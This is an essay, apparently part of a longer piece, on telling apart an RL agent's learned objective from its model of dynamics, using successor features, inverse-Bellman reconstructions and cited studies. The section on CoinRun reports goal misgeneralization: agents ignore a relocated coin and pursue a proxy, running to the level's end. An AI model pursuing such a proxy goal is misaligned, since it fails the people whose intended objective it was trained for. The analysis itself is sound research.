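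Features that a network learns by predicting reward are a milder case. They keep whatever distinguishes the training rewards, so different training rewards would have produced different features and a different ψ. Laplacian eigenfunctions, in contrast, come from transitions alone, so they would be the same for any reward, provided that the policy gathering the data does not depend on reward.

But ψ also depends on the agent's policy, and a greedy agent uses its reward weights to choose its policy. A robot that seeks chargers predicts more visits to chargers than one that seeks shelves, even if both predict the effects of every action perfectly. So transition-only features keep the objective out of φ, but ψ still depends on it.

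### What a value function can show on its own

Some agents have no ψ or w to inspect, only a value function. For a known policy and environment, rearranging the Bellman equation gives a reward that makes those values exactly right:

r_V(s) = V̂(s) − γ E[V̂(s′)].

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function has only one value function under a given policy. If rewards depend only on the state, the formula also gives exactly one reward function for each value function. The agent in the two-state world has the values (2.5, 2), so the matching rewards are 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 in A and 2 − 1 = 1 in B. On this reading, the agent forecasts perfectly and all of its error is in its objective, which is (1.5, 1) instead of (1, 2).

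However, the agent learned the reward (1, 1), not (1.5, 1). The extra 0.5 in A is the negative of the agent's Bellman error. In general r_V = r̂ − δ·ŵ, so the reconstruction includes every inconsistency in the forecast as part of the reward.

The result holds widely. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the one-to-one correspondence for action values under a fixed policy, including in continuous spaces. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) has a version for optimal behaviour, in which any continuous function Q(s, a) is the optimal action-value function for the reward

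Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. One can therefore describe an agent with absurd value estimates as perfectly informed and pursuing a strange goal. This can fail if the engineer insists that reward depends only on the state. Each action's value then implies a reward for the state in which the agent takes it, and the implied rewards may disagree.

To blame the dynamics instead, she would keep the true rewards and look for transition probabilities that produce the agent's values. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation in this direction. The expected value of the next state has to be

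(V̂(s) − r(s))/γ,

which for A is (2.5 − 1)/0.5 = 3. But the agent's only values are 2.5 and 2, and no average of them is 3. State B needs an expected next value of 0, which is impossible too. In a world with finitely many states, some transition probabilities fit V̂ and r exactly if and only if the required next value of every state lies between the smallest and largest values in V̂.

Using the agent's own rewards (1, 1) does not help, because A still needs a next value of 3. The forecast ψ̂(A) = (1, 1.5) adds up to 2.5 discounted steps, but with γ = ½ every path has 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. So no belief about where A leads could produce this forecast. "Wrong about the dynamics" suggests a coherent but false model of the world, and this agent doesn't have one. (The check is basis-free, since it asks what value the agent forecasts for a constant reward of 1.)

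Other value functions allow both readings. Suppose an agent gives B the correct value of 4 but gives A a value of 2.67 instead of 3. It would arrive at these values if it had the right rewards but expected to stay in A half the time, or if it had the right transitions but a reward of 0.67 for A instead of 1.

If the rewards are known, transitions are deterministic, and no two states have the same value, a single value function is enough to determine every next state. In the delivery robot's first building, the state after the hallway must have value (2 − 0)/0.5 = 4, and only the mailroom has that value. Adamczyk proves that the method still works when the value estimates have small errors. With the robot's discount factor and values 2 apart, each estimate can be off by almost 1/3.

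### The critic in CoinRun

This matters for claims that an agent's objective failed to generalise. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization rather than a failure of capabilities, and says that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics and the reward function, respectively.

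Each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated value. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, while the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. The researchers concluded that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

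Comparing values shows that this critic does not respond to coins, which is true in any basis, but it does not show why the value is high beside the wall. Suppose the character is one step from the wall, a coin gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. A critic with a reward error, which has learned that walls give 10, outputs 9. A critic with a prediction error, which has learned that coins give 10 but also that the next step always leads to a coin, outputs 9 as well.

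The missing effect of the coin does not settle the choice between them, because even a critic with the right reward function might not give a higher value when a coin is in view. In training, the position in the level was enough to predict when the character would collect the coin, so the critic may never have learned to forecast anything from the sight of one. A critic also estimates value under the actor's policy, so if the actor usually runs past coins in the middle of a level, even an accurate critic should rate them well below 10.

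The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares how probable a path is for an agent that pursues some reward function and for a policy without a goal, and does not use the critic. In a small grid world, the resulting probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 when the policy went to the goal's old position and 0.07 when it got stuck. However, the suggested models of a goal-directed agent assume that it pursues its reward competently in the real environment, so a systematic mistake about the environment will tend to look like a different reward function. For example, an agent with the right reward function but a false forecast of where coins are could take the same path to the end of the level as an agent rewarded for reaching the end.

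Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour. This improvement doesn't show which factor was faulty either, because those levels contain new evidence about both where coins are and what gives reward. A separate output for immediate reward would have been more informative, because an engineer could have compared its predictions for a wall and for a coin.

### Several goals with known rewards

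Agents that learn values for many goals reveal more about their dynamics. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract a model of the environment from such an agent's action values. For each goal g they write

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) M_g(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′, and M_g(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value from there. The engineer knows everything in this equation except the transition probabilities P. Each goal adds one equation, and each possible next state adds one unknown.

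With too few goals, different transition probabilities can give identical values. In a maze with one goal, for example, you can tell from the values whether a step brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant states it leads to. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single generic goal is enough if the environment is finite and deterministic. If transitions are random, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

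The method often needed fewer goals in practice. In three versions of a four-room grid, 1 goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, 4 when there was wind and 20 when the agent could be teleported. Another agent learned to move a simulated arm to four target positions. Policies trained entirely inside the model extracted from this agent were nearly optimal for reaching particular angular velocities, which the agent had never had as a goal. In another environment, agents trained on velocities and agents trained on positions yielded almost the same model. This is good evidence that a value-based agent can contain information about dynamics that doesn't depend on its objective.

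The extraction relies on knowing the rewards. If the engineer doesn't know them, she can pick any transition matrix P and set r_g = V_g − γPV_g for every goal, which reproduces all the values exactly. More goals do not help, because each one adds another unknown reward function.

Successor features provide such equations too, because an agent with d independent features forecasts the value of d independent reward functions. In the two-state world, two features give two equations for A. Solving them gives a "probability" of 0 that A leads to A and 1.5 that A leads to B. This solution is the same in every basis, and it confirms that no possible transitions match the agent's forecast. The nearest genuine probabilities are the true ones, 0 and 1. An engineer who allowed only genuine probabilities would therefore conclude that the agent understands the dynamics perfectly, and would find the error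 in its forecast only by checking how poorly those probabilities fit the equations.

### Changing one thing at a time

Barreto and colleagues claim that an agent only has to relearn the module that changed, which is an argument for the names. An engineer can test the claim by changing only the rewards, then only the transitions, and recording which factor has to change.

If the features and policy are fixed and all the rewards lie in the span, the agent passes the test, because new rewards change only w and new transitions change only ψ. This holds in every basis. If w changes to w′, then C⁻ᵀw changes to C⁻ᵀw′ while Cψ stays the same, and new transitions likewise change Cψ but not C⁻ᵀw. The test can therefore justify the names of the two factors, but it cannot be used to choose a basis or to interpret a single feature.

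Agents that learn their features may fail the test:

| Features | Only the rewards change | Only the transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with all rewards in the span | w changes | ψ changes |
| One feature equal to the current reward | φ and ψ change | ψ changes |
| Eigenvectors of the transition matrix | w changes | φ, ψ and w change |

Training on transitions alone keeps the objective out of the features, but it makes the weights depend on the dynamics, which may make the last row surprising. In the two-state world, the eigenvectors are a constant and an indicator of A, and the rewards (1, 2) have the weights (2, −1). If B leads back to A instead of to itself, the eigenvectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the same rewards have the weights (1.5, −0.5). An engineer who saw only the weights might think that the objective had changed.

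How the reward is written can also mix the two factors. Skalse and Abate describe how to replace a reward for a whole transition, r(s, a, s′), with its expected value given the state and action. The two versions give the same values under the transition probabilities used to compute that expectation, but not necessarily under others. Suppose a robot earns 3 for arriving at the dock. If the door always opens, the action "go to the dock" has an expected reward of 3. If the door starts to stick half the time, the expected reward falls to 1.5, although arriving still earns 3. An agent that stores rewards by state and action therefore has to revise its "objective" even though only the dynamics have changed.

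Barreto and colleagues remark, for a similar reason, that a weight may express how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is. Suppose a charger is worth 2 to a robot when it has power and nothing when it doesn't, and it has power half the time. If the robot's states record only that a charger is there, the charger's weight is 1. If the power then becomes constant, the weight rises to 2, which is a change of objective. If the states also record whether the charger has power, the weight is 2 all along, and the same event changes the transitions, which is a change of dynamics.

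### Dynamics that drift

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) changed the transitions gradually during training. In one environment, an agent moved through four slippery rooms where its chosen action was sometimes replaced by another, and the probability of replacement drifted. In others, the mass of a simulated walking body drifted.

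One method keeps a chain of several copies of the parameters that produce ψ. The fastest copy learns from each new error, and each slower copy moves gradually towards its neighbours, so that the agent can keep old knowledge while it adapts. This worked better than applying the same mechanism to ordinary action values. Methods that protected old knowledge also did better than methods that reset parts of the network to make learning easier.

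According to Chua and colleagues, φ and ψ adapt to the changing dynamics, while w holds the reward parameters and does not track those changes. The training losses do not guarantee this division. One loss fits w to make φ·w match the reward, so w can change with the basis of φ even if the reward function is constant. The other loss trains only the product ψ·w.

The experiments show that stabilising ψ works better than stabilising action values when the dynamics drift. But they compare two ways of storing forecasts, not the "dynamics" factor with the "objective" factor. One could check that w does not track the drift by recording the predicted reward φ·w on a fixed set of states, since changes in w alone might only reflect a changing feature basis.

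### Separate weights for the dynamics

A more explicit way to earn the names is to give the dynamics their own weights. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, assume that each transition probability is the inner product of some transition features and a vector p that describes the environment, such as its friction or wind. They write the successor features as ψ = τᵀp, where τ is a learned matrix for each state and action, so that

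Q = pᵀτw.

An engineer can now change p for a new environment and w for a new reward.

There are two bases to choose instead of one. For any invertible matrices C and D, replacing w by C⁻ᵀw, p by D⁻ᵀp and τ by DτCᵀ leaves every prediction the same, provided the two sets of features change to match. Nikulski and colleagues require the entries of p to be non-negative and add up to 1, and note that the transition features can absorb any rescaling. That fixes the scale of p but, as with the users' weights on a simplex, it needn't fix the transition features. So the names seem better deserved here, although the coordinates are no less arbitrary.

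The formula also treats rewards and dynamics more alike than they are. It is exact if p describes the environment for which the agent learned τ, but for a different p it is exact only for the first transition. Suppose the agent learned τ where A leads to B, but under the new p, A always leads back to A. With rewards of 1 in A and 2 in B, the formula uses the new dynamics for one step and the old ones from then on, which gives 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, where 3 is the value of A under the old dynamics. The true value is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

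Value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, because the probabilities multiply along a path. Similarly, Skalse and Abate express the expected return as the inner product of the reward function and an occupancy measure, which lists how often a policy makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. One can compute this measure without knowing the reward. I think this asymmetry is the best mathematical reason for treating the two factors differently, though it only applies for a fixed policy.

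On a grid-based benchmark with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, the full method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%. Versions of the same architecture reached 91.3% when only the dynamics varied in training and 86.8% when only the rewards did. Both kinds of variation therefore helped, but the gap between the two restricted versions might only reflect how strongly each kind affects the best action on this benchmark.

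### Latent linear models

Features may also encode dynamics. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) distinguishes value-predictive features, which suffice to predict the value of one policy, from reward-predictive features, which suffice to predict the expected rewards after any sequence of actions. Reward-predictive features therefore have to encode information about both transitions and rewards. The paper connects successor features with linear action models, which use a matrix to predict the next features from the current ones.

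For a fixed policy, let K be the matrix with E[φ(s′)] = Kφ(s). Replacing φ with Cφ, for an invertible matrix C, turns K into CKC⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Since these eigenvalues do not depend on the basis or on the reward weights w, they look like an ideal summary of the agent's dynamics.

However, they can miss an error. In the two-state world, the true K sends A's features (1, 0) to (0, 1), while the agent's forecast implies a matrix that sends them to (0, 1.5). Both matrices leave B's features unchanged, and both have eigenvalues 0 and 1. Multiplying the agent's second feature by 2/3 turns its matrix into the true one, which is why its forecast looked perfect in that basis. One can find the error only by checking the matrix against real states. A is followed by B, whose features in the agent's original basis are (0, 1), while the agent's matrix predicts (0, 1.5).

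The eigenvalues can also depend on the objective, because the rewards may determine which features the agent learns. If the agent's only feature is the reward, and the reward is 1 in both states, the feature never changes and K is 1. If the reward is instead 1 in A and 0 in B, the feature is always 0 after one step and K is 0. The world and the policy are the same in both cases.

In an example from Lehnert and Littman, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid and receives a reward for entering the right-hand column. A reward-predictive representation can merge the cells of each column into one state, leaving a corridor of three states in which moving up or down does nothing. If the reward were for entering the top row, the representation could merge the cells of each row instead, and moving left or right would do nothing. Both models are accurate, but they describe different aspects of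 the same grid, depending on the objective.

### Caring and the division of possibilities

Philosophers have raised the same issue about people. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2025) argues that what someone values lies partly in how they divide the world into possibilities, not only in the rewards and expected values they assign. In one of her examples, a man who cares about birds is buying windows. He compares single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more for birds' safety. If values lay only in rewards and expected values, he would fully value birds and merely frame his decision badly. On her view, he is ambivalent about birds if he keeps ignoring the distinctions that matter to them.

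One objection is that a person's categories might only reflect what they value. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents, such as a maze-walker whose designer chooses its states to suit its reward. Human categories also come from language, from culture and from values that a person has since given up. Someone who has left a religion may still plan meals by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Their current rewards don't explain that question, but it influences what they eat.

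In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) start from the idea that goals influence how people categorize objects. For example, a person may sort objects by whether they are edible when hungry, and by whether they can produce heat when cold. Aronowitz's argument includes the more contentious claim that the categories are part of the person's values, which this influence doesn't by itself show.

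Her distinction applies fairly directly to agents that learn features on early tasks and then freeze them. The weights change with the current reward, while the features keep the distinctions that mattered for earlier rewards. If those earlier tasks never treated two kinds of object differently, there may be no w that ranks one above the other. Whether to call this a limit on what the agent can represent or on what it can value depends partly on what "value" means.
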